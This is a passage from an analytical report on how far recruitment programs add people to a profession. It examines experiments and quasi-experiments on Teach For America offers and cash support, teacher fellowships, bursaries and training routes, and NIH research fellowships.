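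## Experiments on Teach For America's job offers

Dobbie and Fryer compared people TFA admitted with people it narrowly rejected. But admitting someone adds nobody to teaching if they decline the offer, and more than a fifth of the people TFA admitted in 2011–12 declined. Two randomised trials tested ways to get more admitted applicants to join, the first with a one-sentence message and the second with money. A follow-up to the second trial measured relabelling directly by searching for everyone who had been in the trial, including people who never joined TFA, to find out who was teaching.

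### One extra line in the offer letter

In *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?*, Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler (2017) added a sentence to the end of randomly chosen TFA offer emails, saying that more than 84% of the people admitted the year before had accepted and expressing the hope that the reader would too. The trial compared 3,348 people who received this sentence with 3,337 who received the standard letter. The standard letter already expressed much the same hope, so the acceptance rate was the only new information.

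Of the people who received the standard letter, 77.3% accepted. The extra line raised acceptance by 1.8 percentage points, but this estimate is not very secure because it is statistically significant at the 5% level only after adjusting for applicants' backgrounds. The evidence is stronger for the start of the second school year, when 58% of the standard-letter group were still teaching for TFA and the share was about 3 points higher in the group that got the extra line. Evidently, the line had not just brought in people who soon quit.

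Most people would have accepted anyway, so the line could change the decisions of only the 22.7% who would have refused. The persuasion rate is the share of those people who change their minds:

**persuasion rate = (acceptance with the line − acceptance without it) ÷ (1 − acceptance without it)**

If TFA sent 1,000 standard letters, 227 people would refuse. Adding the line would persuade about 18 of them to accept, a persuasion rate of 8%. (The published rate is 8.4%, slightly more than these rounded figures give.) The researchers cite a rate of 11% for door-to-door fundraising. The line accounts for a much smaller share of acceptances, about 2%, because 773 of the 791 people who would accept with the line would also have accepted without it.

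### Why the undecided responded more

Coffman and colleagues expected the line to work best on people who were close to joining but unsure. In their model, people take a high acceptance rate as a sign that TFA is worth joining, and each person joins if they think the rate is above a personal threshold. One sentence changes beliefs only a little, so it affects only people who were already near their threshold. Few people are that close in a group where 95% accept. In a group where very few accept, the doubters tend to have thresholds close to 84% or higher, so hearing that figure does little to persuade them. The researchers calculated that the effect should be larger than average in groups where between 66% and 77% accept the offer after receiving the standard letter.

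They then looked at three groups in that range.

| Group | Accepted the standard letter | Effect of the line (points) | Effect on everyone else (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered their first-choice region and subject | 70.7% | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| Below-median score for fit with TFA | 72.4% | +3.9 | +0.4 |
| Not certain they would join | 75.1% | +3.3 | −1.5 |

None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The contrast is clearest for certainty, but people had already read the letter when TFA asked how certain they had been, so the line could have influenced their answers. The researchers found no sign that it did. For region and subject, the difference between 3.2 and 1.0 could be due to chance.

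In June 2012 the researchers asked admitted applicants to guess the share of offers accepted that year, and 44% of them replied. The average guess was 68% among people who had received the standard letter and 69.3% among those who had seen the extra line. The gap was 3.5 points for people in the latest admissions round and close to zero for those who had received their offers five to seven months earlier. People may have forgotten the figure after acting on it.

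TFA later included a similar line in all its admissions letters. The line cost nothing, so even a small gain was worthwhile for TFA. But the researchers followed people only through TFA's records, which don't show who was teaching elsewhere. Some of the 18 people per 1,000 might otherwise have taken an ordinary teaching job, and the trial can't show how many. TFA might also make fewer offers if more people accept. If it fills a fixed number of places, as it did in 2007, the line would change who joined without increasing the number of corps members.

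### Extra cash before the first salary

Someone who graduates in May and joins TFA trains for about six weeks in the summer, may have to move to another city, and gets no salary until the school year starts around September. TFA offers grants and interest-free loans to help with these costs, and about 40% of the people it admits apply for them. Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019), in *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, varied the amounts offered to 7,295 of these applicants, who were due to start teaching in 2015, 2016 or 2017. Most had already agreed to join, but about a quarter were not teaching for TFA on the first day of school.

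TFA sets the standard package by estimating an applicant's costs and subtracting what the applicant can afford to contribute. It never offers more than the estimated costs, which leaves people in debt with too little. For example, if an applicant faces costs of $5,000 and can contribute $1,000, they get $4,000, which is enough. An applicant with the same costs who owes $1,000 more on credit cards than they have in the bank needs $6,000 by TFA's formula, but gets only $5,000. About a tenth of the applicants in the trial needed more than their estimated costs in this way. On average, they had $241 in the bank, $6,490 of credit card debt and $19,693 of private student loans.

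The researchers randomly assigned applicants to receive the standard package alone or with an extra $600 grant or loan. They later added a group that received an extra $1,200 grant. Applicants did not know that the packages differed.

Among the neediest tenth, 61% of those with the standard package were teaching for TFA on the first day of school. The extra $600 loan raised that share by 12.2 percentage points, the $600 grant by 11.4 points and the $1,200 grant by 17.1 points. The extra money had no detectable effect on the other nine tenths. In the third year the researchers offered most of them an extra $1,800, which also had no detectable effect.

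An effect in only one tenth of the applicants could easily be a fluke, since one group out of ten may stand out by chance. The researchers had not predicted the pattern but noticed it after two years of data. They also did not register the trial until May 2019, after it had ended, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments (*Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, 2019). But they used the third year to test the pattern on new applicants, and it appeared again, with gains of 9.8, 14.8 and 21.9 points for the same three offers. Only the last gain was individually significant at the 5% level. They also shuffled the treatment labels at random 100,000 times, and only 293 of the shuffles produced an equally strong result anywhere in the range of need.

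### Why loans worked as well as grants

A grant raises an applicant's total pay and provides money when they need it. An interest-free loan provides the same money at the same time, but it hardly raises their pay because they have to return the money in 18 monthly instalments. If applicants had been deciding based on pay, grants should have worked much better than loans. Among the neediest tenth, loans worked about as well, which suggests that these applicants were short of cash at the time and did not need higher pay to choose teaching.

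A survey of the applicants also supports this. Those in the neediest tenth who had taken private-sector jobs reported earning about $42,700 on average, almost the same as the $43,300 they reported for teaching with TFA. The private-sector jobs may have been easier to take because they started sooner and cost less to move into.

The neediest applicants also had more trouble borrowing. The survey asked people with the standard package whether they had needed more money and, if so, whether they had tried to get it from a bank, a credit card company, friends or family. Of those who had needed more, 24% of the neediest and 14% of everyone else reported at least one refusal. The figures rise to 40% and 27% if they include people who had not asked because they expected a refusal.

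TFA could target its money more precisely than the Army could with enlistment bonuses, because people who apply for TFA funding submit tax returns, pay stubs and bank records. TFA can use these to identify in advance those most likely to respond to the money.

### How many would have taught anyway

Someone who can't afford to join TFA may find a teaching job near home, without moving or spending the summer in training. If so, extra cash would increase TFA's numbers without adding a teacher to the profession. *Liquidity for teachers*, a 2023 follow-up by Coffman, Conlon and colleagues, tracked the same 7,295 people for at least three school years to see how often this happened.

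The researchers combined grants and loans and estimated the effect of each extra $100. Among the neediest tenth of applicants, an extra $100 raised the share who started teaching for TFA by 1.80 percentage points. It raised the share teaching anywhere by 1.17 points in the first year, 0.70 in the second and 0.44 in the third. The table shows these effects as the number of people per 1,000 of the neediest applicants offered an extra $100.

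| School year | More people in TFA | More people teaching anywhere | Would have been teaching anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Second | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Third | – | 4 | – |

In the first year, about a third of the people who joined TFA because of the money would otherwise have taught elsewhere, and the other two thirds would not have taught. Among the neediest applicants with the standard package, 61% started with TFA and roughly another 12% taught elsewhere. Nearly a third of those who did not join TFA were therefore teaching anyway, which is close to the estimate.

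By the second year, more than half of the extra corps members would have been teaching without the money, mainly because more people with the standard package had found teaching jobs outside TFA. The share of that group teaching outside TFA rose from about 12% to 18%. Most of the extra corps members stayed in TFA, as the effect on completing the two-year program was 1.53 points per $100, or 85% of the effect on starting it, even though many had loans to repay in the meantime. The extra cash seems to have led some people to start teaching about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

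All of these estimates depend on a small number of people, since only 541 of the neediest applicants received offers of extra money. Given the amounts offered, the estimates imply that the trial produced about 69 more corps members but only 45 more teachers in the first year, 27 in the second and 17 in the third. The margin of error for the first-year gain of 12 per 1,000 runs from about 4 to 19, so the share relabelled could be anywhere from close to zero to three quarters. The second-year gain is on the edge of statistical significance, and the third-year gain is well short of it.

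### What public profiles can miss

To find people who had not joined TFA, seven research assistants searched the internet for 13 months, starting in June 2020. They used each person's name, college and graduation year, and looked first on LinkedIn, then on Twitter, Facebook, school staff directories and classroom websites. They found at least some employment information for 6,036 people, or 83%. The researchers counted someone as teaching in a given year if TFA's records, a public page or the earlier survey showed them teaching that year.

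Without the public pages, the estimated effect on teaching anywhere would have been 1.63 points in the first year and 1.58 in the second, which would have suggested hardly any relabelling. The search of those pages found people teaching outside TFA who did not appear in the other sources, and including them reduced the estimates to 1.17 and 0.70.

The search probably missed other applicants who taught outside TFA. TFA's records cover every corps member, but the researchers could identify people teaching elsewhere only through survey answers or information online. Among the neediest applicants with the standard package, they had no information on 7% in the first year and 16% in the second.

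The main estimates treat these missing people as not teaching. That assumption makes little difference, because people were about equally likely to be missing whether or not they had received extra money. If every missing person had been teaching, the effect would be 1.02 points in the first year and 0.59 in the second. Leaving them out gives 1.12 and 0.75. Only a large difference between the missing people in the two groups would change the result much.

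Incomplete LinkedIn profiles may be a bigger problem. Someone who taught for a year and then went to law school might never list the teaching job. TFA's records would still show the job if it was through TFA, but someone who taught elsewhere would probably be counted as not teaching, and the study would understate relabelling.

There are no TFA records for the third year, so the estimate relies entirely on public pages and the survey. Coffman and colleagues report that with these sources alone, they would not have detected even the first-year effect on joining TFA, which is clear in TFA's own records. The lack of a significant result in the third year is therefore poor evidence that the effect had disappeared.

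### How the earlier survey compares

The 2019 paper had already estimated relabelling from a survey, which about half of the neediest applicants answered. Their answers implied that $100 raised the share joining TFA by 1.57 percentage points and the share teaching anywhere by 1.11 points, so about 29% of the extra corps members would have taught anyway. The follow-up's estimate is 35%, which is close given how uncertain both figures are. According to the survey, the additional teachers came mainly from private-sector jobs, where the share of respondents fell by 1.13 points.

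The two sources differ more on what happened after the two-year commitment. The estimated effect on teaching was still 1.16 points per $100 in the survey, but 0.44 in the follow-up. When the survey went out in May 2018, only the first of the three groups of applicants had reached that stage, so the other two were reporting what they expected to do.

Coffman and colleagues used the survey figure to estimate that joining TFA made people about 50 percentage points more likely to be teaching two years later, which they noted was similar to Dobbie and Fryer's result from the admission cut-off. Dividing the follow-up's 0.44 by 1.80 gives only about 24 points. That estimate's margin of error includes both zero and 50, so the cash trial doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

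### What an additional teacher cost

Because applicants repay the loans, the main cost of lending is interest. By the 2023 paper's calculations, a government that borrowed at 6% and lent to the neediest applicants without interest would spend $647 per additional first-year teacher. If the second- and third-year estimates are also right, the cost is about $328 per additional year of teaching. Grants would cost far more, up to about $8,500 per additional first-year teacher.

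The loans are this cheap only if everyone repays and the lender can identify the neediest tenth of applicants. If $5 of every $100 were never repaid, the cost of an additional first-year teacher would rise from $647 to about $1,070. Offering the same loans to all applicants would raise the cost roughly tenfold, because the other nine tenths did not respond.

These costs do not account for displacement. The researchers followed applicants, so they don't know whom the schools would otherwise have hired. They cite an estimate that the United States had at least 36,000 vacant teaching posts and another 163,000 filled by underqualified teachers. Such shortages make displacement less likely. But if half of the 12 additional teachers per 1,000 each displaced another qualified teacher, the net gain would be 6 per 1,000, or a third of the increase in TFA's own numbers.

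### What applicants said and did in Argentina

The survey answers about future teaching were a poor substitute for later employment data. An experiment with applicants to Enseñá por Argentina (ExA), a nonprofit modelled on TFA, tested more directly whether applicants do what they say they will. In *More than Words*, Ganimian, Alfonso and Santiago randomly assigned all 1,017 people who had completed an application in 2012 to one of three surveys.

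The first survey asked about applicants' motives and expectations. The second told applicants that corps members might have to teach at several schools, might learn which schools only the day before classes began, and might have to move the next year. The third gave figures for pay during the program and later in a teaching career. More than half of those who received the first survey expected to earn more than ExA's corps members did, so the pay figures were news to many applicants.

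Almost nobody who received the first survey said they wanted to withdraw. Learning about working conditions raised that share by 25 percentage points, and learning about pay raised it by 31 points. But the researchers found no difference between the groups in how many people later declined, ignored or missed a stage of the selection process. They suggest that the surveys briefly drew attention to the drawbacks, which affected people's answers but not their decisions.

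The evidence that people's decisions did not change is weaker than it looks. ExA invited only 327 of the 1,017 applicants to the next stage, so the rest had no chance to turn it down. If everyone whom the information led to say they would withdraw had done so when invited, withdrawals among all applicants would have risen by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. The margins of error exclude only increases above 12 points for working conditions and 9 points for pay, so the experiment could barely have detected a rise of that size.

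The dropout figures are also inconsistent. Ganimian and colleagues report that 32% of applicants in the comparison group dropped out, but their chart of the selection process shows only 178 people, or 17.5% of all applicants, declining, ignoring or missing a stage up to the summer training. Even if all 36 people who attended the training had quit before the school year, the total would be only 21%.

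Applicants with higher college grades may have been an exception. They were more likely to drop out if they had learned about the working conditions, but not if they had learned about pay. *Calling Their Bluff*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a similar pattern for applicants with high grades or high selection scores. If the pattern is real, a program that is frank about its drawbacks could lose some of its strongest candidates. But the researchers tested six characteristics against two kinds of information, and twelve comparisons would produce a result this strong by chance about one time in twelve.

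The finding about what people said is much more secure. A few facts about the job made a quarter or more of applicants say they would withdraw, only days or weeks after applying. Participants asked what they would have done without a program could therefore give very different answers depending on what they have just read or heard.

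## Teacher scholarships, school courses and alternative routes

TFA's extra grants and loans went to people who already had a teaching job offer. Other programs try to influence people earlier. California paid students who had started teacher training, England pays graduates to start it, and Maryland offers teenagers a course about teaching. New York City expanded a faster route into teaching, and researchers could see which kinds of teachers the newcomers replaced.

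### California's Governor's Teaching Fellowship

In 2000 California began offering $20,000 to trainee teachers with strong academic records if they would work for four years in a low-performing school, defined as one in the bottom half of the state's rankings by test results. The state paid the full amount at once, and recipients had to return $5,000 for each year they did not serve. Spread over four years, the award was worth about 15% of a new teacher's salary. The state gave it to 245 people in the first year and 945 in the second, then ended the program because of high overheads and a tight budget.

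The fellowship was open only to people already taking a postgraduate course that led to a teaching licence. It might have stopped a few of them from giving up on teaching, but its main purpose was to change where they taught.

A simple comparison between fellows and other trainees could overstate the fellowship's effect, because the people who applied may already have wanted to teach in struggling schools. It could also understate the effect, because the selectors were looking for the strongest candidates, who could most easily have found jobs elsewhere.

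Steele, Murnane and Willett (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives Help Low-Performing Schools Attract and Keep Academically Talented Teachers?*, avoided this problem by comparing people who trained during the two fellowship years with people who trained before or after. Someone who trained in 1999 or 2003 couldn't get a fellowship, however suitable they were. Few people could have timed their training to qualify, since the state announced the award only in mid-November of its first year and did little to publicise it. The data covered 27,106 trainees who had signed up for a separate state program that repaid teachers' student loans and recorded which schools they joined.

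Only about 5% of those who trained in the fellowship years received the award, so even an effect of 28 percentage points on fellows would raise the share of all trainees entering low-performing schools by just 1.4 points. A small shift in the job market could do the same. The researchers therefore also used differences between universities. Trainees at the University of California were about 20 points more likely to win a fellowship than similar trainees elsewhere. If the fellowship worked, the share entering low-performing schools should have risen several points more among University of California trainees than among the others during those two years, then fallen back.

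From these comparisons, Steele and colleagues estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of teaching in a low-performing school within two years by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error from 14.5 to 41.6. The collapse of technology companies around 2001 might also have changed able graduates' career choices, but the estimate stayed between 28 and 32 points when the researchers left out the earliest or latest trainees.

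Of the 718 fellows in the data, 392 (55%) took a job in a low-performing school within two years. Subtracting the award's estimated 28-point effect leaves about 27% who would have done so anyway. So roughly half of the fellows working in these schools would have been there without the award, though the margin of error allows anything from a quarter to three quarters. The paper describes this result inconsistently. In one passage, two of every seven award recipients would not otherwise have taken such a job, which fits the estimate. In another, the paper applies the same fraction only to fellows who began work in a low-performing school, which would wrongly imply that five in seven of them were going there anyway.

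In California, the simple comparison, adjusted for background, put the effect at 13.6 points, less than half as much, apparently because the selectors had picked people with good alternatives. For TFA, comparing alumni with other applicants gave nearly the same estimate as using the admission cut-off.

The data leave out 39% of fellows, probably because most of them had too little student debt to join the loan program. Those who did join could already have $11,000 to $19,000 of debt written off for four years of work in shortage subjects or hard-to-staff schools, so the estimate measures the effect of adding $20,000 to an existing incentive. It also counts only jobs in low-performing schools, so a fellow who would otherwise have taught in a high-scoring suburb counts the same as one who would otherwise have left teaching. The first case was probably more common, since everyone in the study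 was training to teach, and each time it happened another school lost a teacher.

After subtracting repayments, the state spent about $14 million on the fellows in the data and gained 203 teachers for low-performing schools, or $69,100 for each teacher gained. These teachers worked about 716 school years there within four years, at $19,600 per school year. The fellowship cost a little over $19,000 for each person who joined, compared with the $6,379 that Steele and colleagues mention TFA spent on each recruit in 2007–08. The $69,100 figure isn't comparable with TFA's because it divides spending by only the teachers gained, while TFA's divides it by everyone who joined.

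About 75% of fellows who started in a low-performing school stayed in such schools for four years, and the same was true of other trainees. The threat of repayment may have kept some less committed fellows in these schools, but the study can't separate that effect from differences in who took the jobs.

How a program pays may matter as well as how much. Steele and colleagues cite Field's analysis of a randomised experiment at New York University's law school. Some students received a scholarship they had to repay if they did not enter public interest law, and others received a loan of equal value that the school would pay off if they did. Students with the scholarship were 36% to 45% more likely to take a first job in public interest law, perhaps because people dislike being in debt even when they expect someone else to clear it.

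### England's training bursaries

England pays bursaries to many postgraduate trainee teachers, with larger amounts for subjects that are short of teachers. For 2024–25 the rates were £28,000 for mathematics, physics, chemistry and computing, £25,000 for subjects such as biology and languages, and £10,000 for others such as English and music, according to Tes, an education magazine. The government planned to spend £196 million on bursaries and other incentives to train in 2024, according to *Teacher training bursaries are effective, so should remain a central tool*, from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which has done much of the research on whether bursaries work.

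Because bursaries change from year to year, researchers can compare applications for the same subject when its bursary was high and low. NFER's *Do bursaries change who applies to teacher training?* estimates that an extra £10,000 is associated with 29% more applications, or a little under 3% per £1,000 if the response is proportional.

People who apply may not go on to teach, however. *The impact of training bursaries on teacher recruitment and retention* (Dawson, Tang and Worth, 2023) therefore used training records and a census of school staff to look at what happened later. NFER's *Teacher training bursaries are effective at supporting long-term teacher supply* gives the main result. Out of 100 people who start training, 41 are still teaching after their fifth year. With a bursary £5,000 higher, the number is 47, or 1.2 more long-serving teachers for each extra £1,000.

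The National Education Union, which represents teachers, called the effect modest and described it as 47 rather than 41 out of 100 trainees staying. NFER found that people who came because of a higher bursary were just as likely to stay as everyone else, so the six additional teachers must come from a larger intake, not from people staying longer, as the union's wording suggests. About 115 people start training instead of 100, and 41% of them stay. This 15% increase is also about what the estimate for applications implies for £5,000, so the additional applicants do not seem to drop out during selection or training any more than others do.

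This is evidence against the worry that financial incentives attract only people who want the money. The policy is still expensive because, as with the Army's bonuses, most of the increase goes to people who would have come anyway. If a bursary rose from £20,000 to £25,000, each additional trainee would cost about £59,000, and each additional teacher still working after five years would cost about £144,000, not counting the cost of training. The alternatives have the same problem. NFER calculated that spending the same sum on payments to early-career teachers would have a similar effect on the number of teachers, and that a general pay rise would have a smaller one.

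Like the Army with its bonuses, the government tends to pay more where recruitment is difficult, which could make bursaries look less effective than they are. Comparing subjects could make them look more effective than they are, because an engineering graduate willing to teach either physics or mathematics may pick whichever pays more. The better-paid subject would then gain a recruit that the other lost.

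Some applicants may also switch between types of training. When bursaries rise, a smaller share of applications goes to routes where trainees work as school employees. If some people on bursary-funded courses would otherwise have trained on the job, counting only those courses would exaggerate the gain. But the share would also fall if the number of applications for employment-based training stayed the same while applications for other routes rose.

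Displacement is probably low in shortage subjects such as physics and high in subjects that attract more trainees than schools need. NFER points out that the government can cut bursaries in the latter to reduce demand. According to Tes, NFER also found that higher bursaries led to more teachers in the schools that struggle most to fill vacancies.

### A teaching course in Maryland high schools

Maryland high schools began introducing the Teacher Academy of Maryland in 2004. Students take four classes. Three cover child development, teaching as a profession and lesson planning, and the other is an internship in a local classroom. Most students begin in tenth grade, at about 15, and those who finish usually take three years. They can earn college credit towards a teaching degree and qualify as classroom assistants.

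Nearly 10% of students who took at least one of the four classes later taught in a Maryland public school, as did 20% of those who finished all four, compared with 1.3% of students in general. Many of the students who took the classes probably signed up because they already wanted to teach.

Blazar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Grow-Your-Own Programs Work?*, avoided this by counting every student in a school, including those who never took the course. Schools introduced it in different years, so the researchers compared the change in the share of students who became teachers at schools that adopted the course with the change over the same period at schools that had not adopted it. The data covered about 226,000 students who started high school between 2008 and 2012. Twenty schools introduced the course in time to affect some of them.

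The table shows the share who taught in a Maryland public school within ten years of starting high school.

| Students | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| White girls | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Black girls | 0.9% | 1.6% |

For all students, the increase was 0.6 percentage points, or 47%. The journal version, published in January 2026, puts it at 45%, according to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools. *This State Invested in Helping High Schoolers Become Teachers. Did It Work?* (Sparks, 2026) applies the 45% to students who had "participated", but the figure covers all students at schools that offered the course, most of whom never took it.

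The estimate is surprisingly large for a course with so few students. According to the records, about 0.7% of the students in the study, or roughly 1,600 people, took at least one class, and about 155 of them became teachers. About 10% of students attended a school when it offered the course, and an effect of 0.6 percentage points on that group comes to about 135 additional teachers. If the estimate is right, nearly nine in ten of those 155 teachers would not have taught without the course. That is hard to believe, because the course attracts students who are interested in teaching.

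Other results in the study are even harder to explain. Among Black girls, the high school graduation rate rose by 2.2 points where schools offered the course, but the offer led only about 7% to take it. About 10% of Black girls did not graduate, so if those who took the course had faced the same risk, getting all of them to graduate would have raised the overall rate by only 0.7 points. Black girls' average earnings also rose by 18%, an increase that such a small group could hardly have produced.

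Incomplete records may partly explain this. Schools did not report the codes that identify these classes until 2012–13, so the data miss some students who took only the first class or two. The course might also have influenced students who did not take it. Or the schools may have improved in other ways at about the same time, such as by adding more career advice.

Blazar and colleagues tested for several such problems. Before schools adopted the course, the share of their students who became teachers had followed a similar trend to that at other schools. The mix of students did not change when the course began. Adjusting for new principals or leaving out any one of the 20 schools made no difference. The course therefore probably brought some people into teaching, but the sizes of the other effects are a reason to suspect that 47% is too high.

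Some of the additional teachers might have entered the profession anyway, but later. The study followed students only to about age 24, and college credits earned in high school could help someone finish a degree sooner. The records also leave out private schools and other states, so persuading a future teacher to stay in Maryland would look the same as adding a new teacher to the profession.

The course seems to have worked differently for White and Black girls. White girls often completed it, and those it brought into teaching mostly earned a teaching degree and a standard licence. Black girls started the course almost as often but rarely finished it. Those who became teachers because of it almost all did so on alternative licences, which let people teach before meeting all the requirements. The college credit was of little use to them, so they may have gone into teaching simply because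 they learned about the job.

Many districts support such courses hoping that their own students will come back to teach, but they may be training teachers for other districts. According to Sparks, most of the white women returned to their home areas, but Black participants tended to choose districts that paid new teachers more and employed more Black staff.

The course costs about $32 per student per year, partly because schools gave it to existing teachers instead of hiring new ones. If that figure covers every student in the school, three years cost $96 per student, or about $16,000 per additional teacher. If it covers only students who take the course, the cost per additional teacher is far lower. Displacement is probably limited too. K-12 Dive reports that Maryland had 886 teaching vacancies in the 2025–26 school year and 6,067 conditionally licensed teachers, who had not yet met the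 full requirements.

### Whom the new teachers replaced in New York City

In the 1999–2000 school year, about 60% of the teachers New York City hired had no teaching certificate. In the schools with the lowest mathematics results, the figure was 73%. State law then tightened the certification rules, and the city began hiring far more people through alternative routes, which let them teach while studying for a certificate.

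The largest of these routes was the New York City Teaching Fellows, which began in 2000. Fellows trained for seven weeks in the summer before taking over a class. The program accepted fewer than 15% of its applicants, but grew from 350 Fellows in its first year to 2,500 three years later. TFA supplied another 1,544 teachers over six years.

Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, report how hiring changed.

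| Share of new teachers | 1999–2000 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | 60% | 7% |
| Alternative routes | 2% | 36% |
| Others, mostly with ordinary certificates | 38% | 57% |

The uncertified share of new teachers fell by 53 percentage points, and the share from alternative routes rose by 34. If the total number of new teachers stayed about the same, teachers from alternative routes filled almost two thirds of the places that uncertified teachers would have taken.

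The city could have achieved much of this by enrolling the people it would have hired as uncertified teachers in an approved program and calling them Fellows. Kane and colleagues think this is unlikely because Fellows differed so much from uncertified teachers. Uncertified teachers had typically attended colleges around the 55th percentile for mathematics scores, compared with the 68th for Fellows and the 74th for TFA teachers. About half of uncertified teachers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 30% of Fellows. With differences this large, the Fellows can't all have been people the city would otherwise have hired uncertified, but a minority could have been. The differences also don't show how many Fellows would otherwise have taken an ordinary training course and taught in New York or somewhere else.

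The number of teachers in the city probably changed little, whatever the Fellows would have done otherwise, because schools had been filling their classrooms with uncertified staff. Since the Fellows almost entirely displaced other teachers, the program's value depends on whether they were better than the ones they replaced.

By the usual measures, Fellows and TFA teachers were better qualified than the uncertified teachers they replaced, and the improvement was greatest in high-poverty schools. They worked in poorer schools than other new teachers did. In the average TFA teacher's school, 89% of pupils qualified for free lunches, compared with 72% in the average uncertified teacher's school. *The Narrowing Gap in New York City Teacher Qualifications and its Implications* (Wyckoff, Boyd and colleagues, 2007) found that the gap in qualifications between teachers in high-poverty and low-poverty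 schools shrank substantially from 2000 to 2005. Among new hires, this came almost entirely from Fellows and TFA teachers replacing uncertified teachers.

The gap in pupils' results between the two kinds of school also narrowed. Wyckoff told Education Week (2008) there was good evidence that better-qualified teachers had helped, but the researchers did not claim to have established the cause. For instance, the new teachers may also have been more motivated, which records of qualifications don't measure.

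Kane and colleagues found much less benefit. They compared pupils in grades four to eight who had similar earlier scores but different kinds of teacher. In mathematics, the pupils of uncertified teachers, certified teachers and Fellows all made about the same progress. TFA teachers' pupils did better by 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. That advantage roughly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how quickly TFA teachers left, since their replacements were beginners. In reading, Fellows' pupils did very slightly worse than those of certified teachers.

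Schools did not assign teachers to classes at random, so small differences like these could reflect differences between pupils. Kane and colleagues cite a randomised trial of TFA by Decker, Mayer and Glazerman that found a clearer benefit in mathematics, where TFA teachers did better than both certified and uncertified colleagues, but no difference in reading. That trial covered TFA in several parts of the country but did not include the Teaching Fellows, who supplied most of New York's new teachers.

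Individual teachers differed far more than the groups did. In elementary school mathematics, the best quarter of teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. Replacing a weak teacher with a strong one therefore produces a large gain, even though the number of teachers stays the same. But a certificate is a poor guide to which teachers are strong, and a degree from a selective college is not much better.

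In the net-additions formula, d counts only recruits who displace someone equally suitable. Uncertified teachers were unsuitable under the state's rules, so by that standard a Fellow who replaced one added a qualified teacher, and d was close to zero. But judged by mathematics scores, the average uncertified teacher was as good as a Fellow, so d was close to one and the program added almost nothing. Showing that a program improves a workforce by replacing people requires evidence of how well both groups do the job.

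### More teachers, moved teachers and different teachers

| Program | Whom it tried to reach | Main change | Biggest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California fellowship | People already training to teach | Same teachers in different schools | How many would otherwise have left teaching |
| England's bursaries | Graduates who might train | More teachers in shortage subjects | How many came from other subjects or routes |
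| Maryland course | High school students | More teachers by their mid-twenties | Whether the effect is really so large |
| New York's alternative routes | People without a teaching certificate | Different teachers in the same posts | Whether pupils learned more |

Which of these is worth paying for depends on the kind of shortage. California was trying to staff low-performing schools rather than enlarge the profession, and a teacher who would otherwise have worked in a suburb is as useful to such a school as one who would otherwise have become a lawyer. But a state that is short of teachers everywhere gains nothing when a teacher moves from one of its schools to another.

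The programs also differ in how many of the people they pay for would have made the same choice anyway. California paid people who were close to taking a job. More than a quarter of them changed their plans, but almost as many were going to low-performing schools anyway. Maryland's course reached students years before they had to choose, when few of them were heading for teaching. Even if the full estimate is right, the course changed the choice about teaching for only 6 of every 1,000 students at a school that offered it. It can still be good value, but only because it costs so little per student.

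## Research fellowships and applicants who narrowly missed them

Researchers are harder to identify than teachers. A physician can treat patients and also run a laboratory, and a scientist who loses a grant may keep publishing. Studies of fellowships and grants therefore measure different outcomes, such as first jobs in research, later grants or published papers, and a program's apparent effect depends partly on which one is used.

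### Physicians who trained at the NIH during the Vietnam War

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, used to bring young physicians to its own laboratories for a few years of research training. During the Vietnam War the government was drafting physicians, and those who joined this program, mocked by some as "Yellow Berets", met their obligation to serve without going into the military. Physicians could therefore apply because they were interested in research, because they wanted to stay out of the war, or both.

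Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021), in *Long-term effects from early exposure to research*, studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH training program between 1965 and 1975. They compared participants with applicants who passed a first screening but were ultimately rejected. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused job after their training, and less likely to switch to purely clinical work later. They also published more and won more grants.

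If participants were twice as likely as rejected applicants to choose research, p1 is twice p0. So about half of the participants who went into research would have done so anyway, provided the comparison is fair. The researchers had no cut-off score to rely on, so they adjusted for differences in the applicants' records. But selectors may have favored applicants whose enthusiasm for research didn't show in those records, in which case the true effect would be smaller.

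The draft probably increased the effect by changing who applied. In peacetime, most applicants for research fellowships already want to do research, and many would find another way into it if rejected. The draft gave physicians who had expected to spend their careers treating patients a strong reason to apply, so the program had more applicants whose careers it could change. A fellowship that attracts only committed researchers might train them just as well but add far fewer people to research.

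Military service may also have affected the comparison group. A physician rejected by the NIH might have spent the next two years as a military doctor, away from any laboratory, whereas a rejected applicant today can usually look for another research post immediately. If many of the rejected physicians did serve, the study's estimate includes the damage that military service did to their research careers as well as the benefit of NIH training.

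### NIH postdoctoral fellowships

Many funders score applications and fund those above a cutoff. Researchers can then compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Dobbie and Fryer did for Teach For America and as some people have proposed for AI safety fellowships.

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines all applications from 1980 to 2000 for NIH postdoctoral fellowships, which support scientists in the first years after their doctorate. Winning a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase, which implies about six publications with a fellowship and five without. An ordinary regression and a regression discontinuity gave similar estimates, so the simpler method would not have been misleading in this case.

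An effect this small makes sense if most rejected applicants found another research job and kept publishing. But an average of one more paper doesn't show whether the fellowship kept anyone in science. Every fellow may have written slightly more, or a few may have written several papers each in years when they would otherwise have been working outside science.

A later study of the same fellowships, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to measuring careers. It found that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. It raised the chance of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. For every 100 fellowships, then, about five or six more people reached that stage than would have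 without them.

This outcome misses anyone who does research without NIH money. A scientist who does research at a drug company looks the same in the grant records as one who has become a lawyer.

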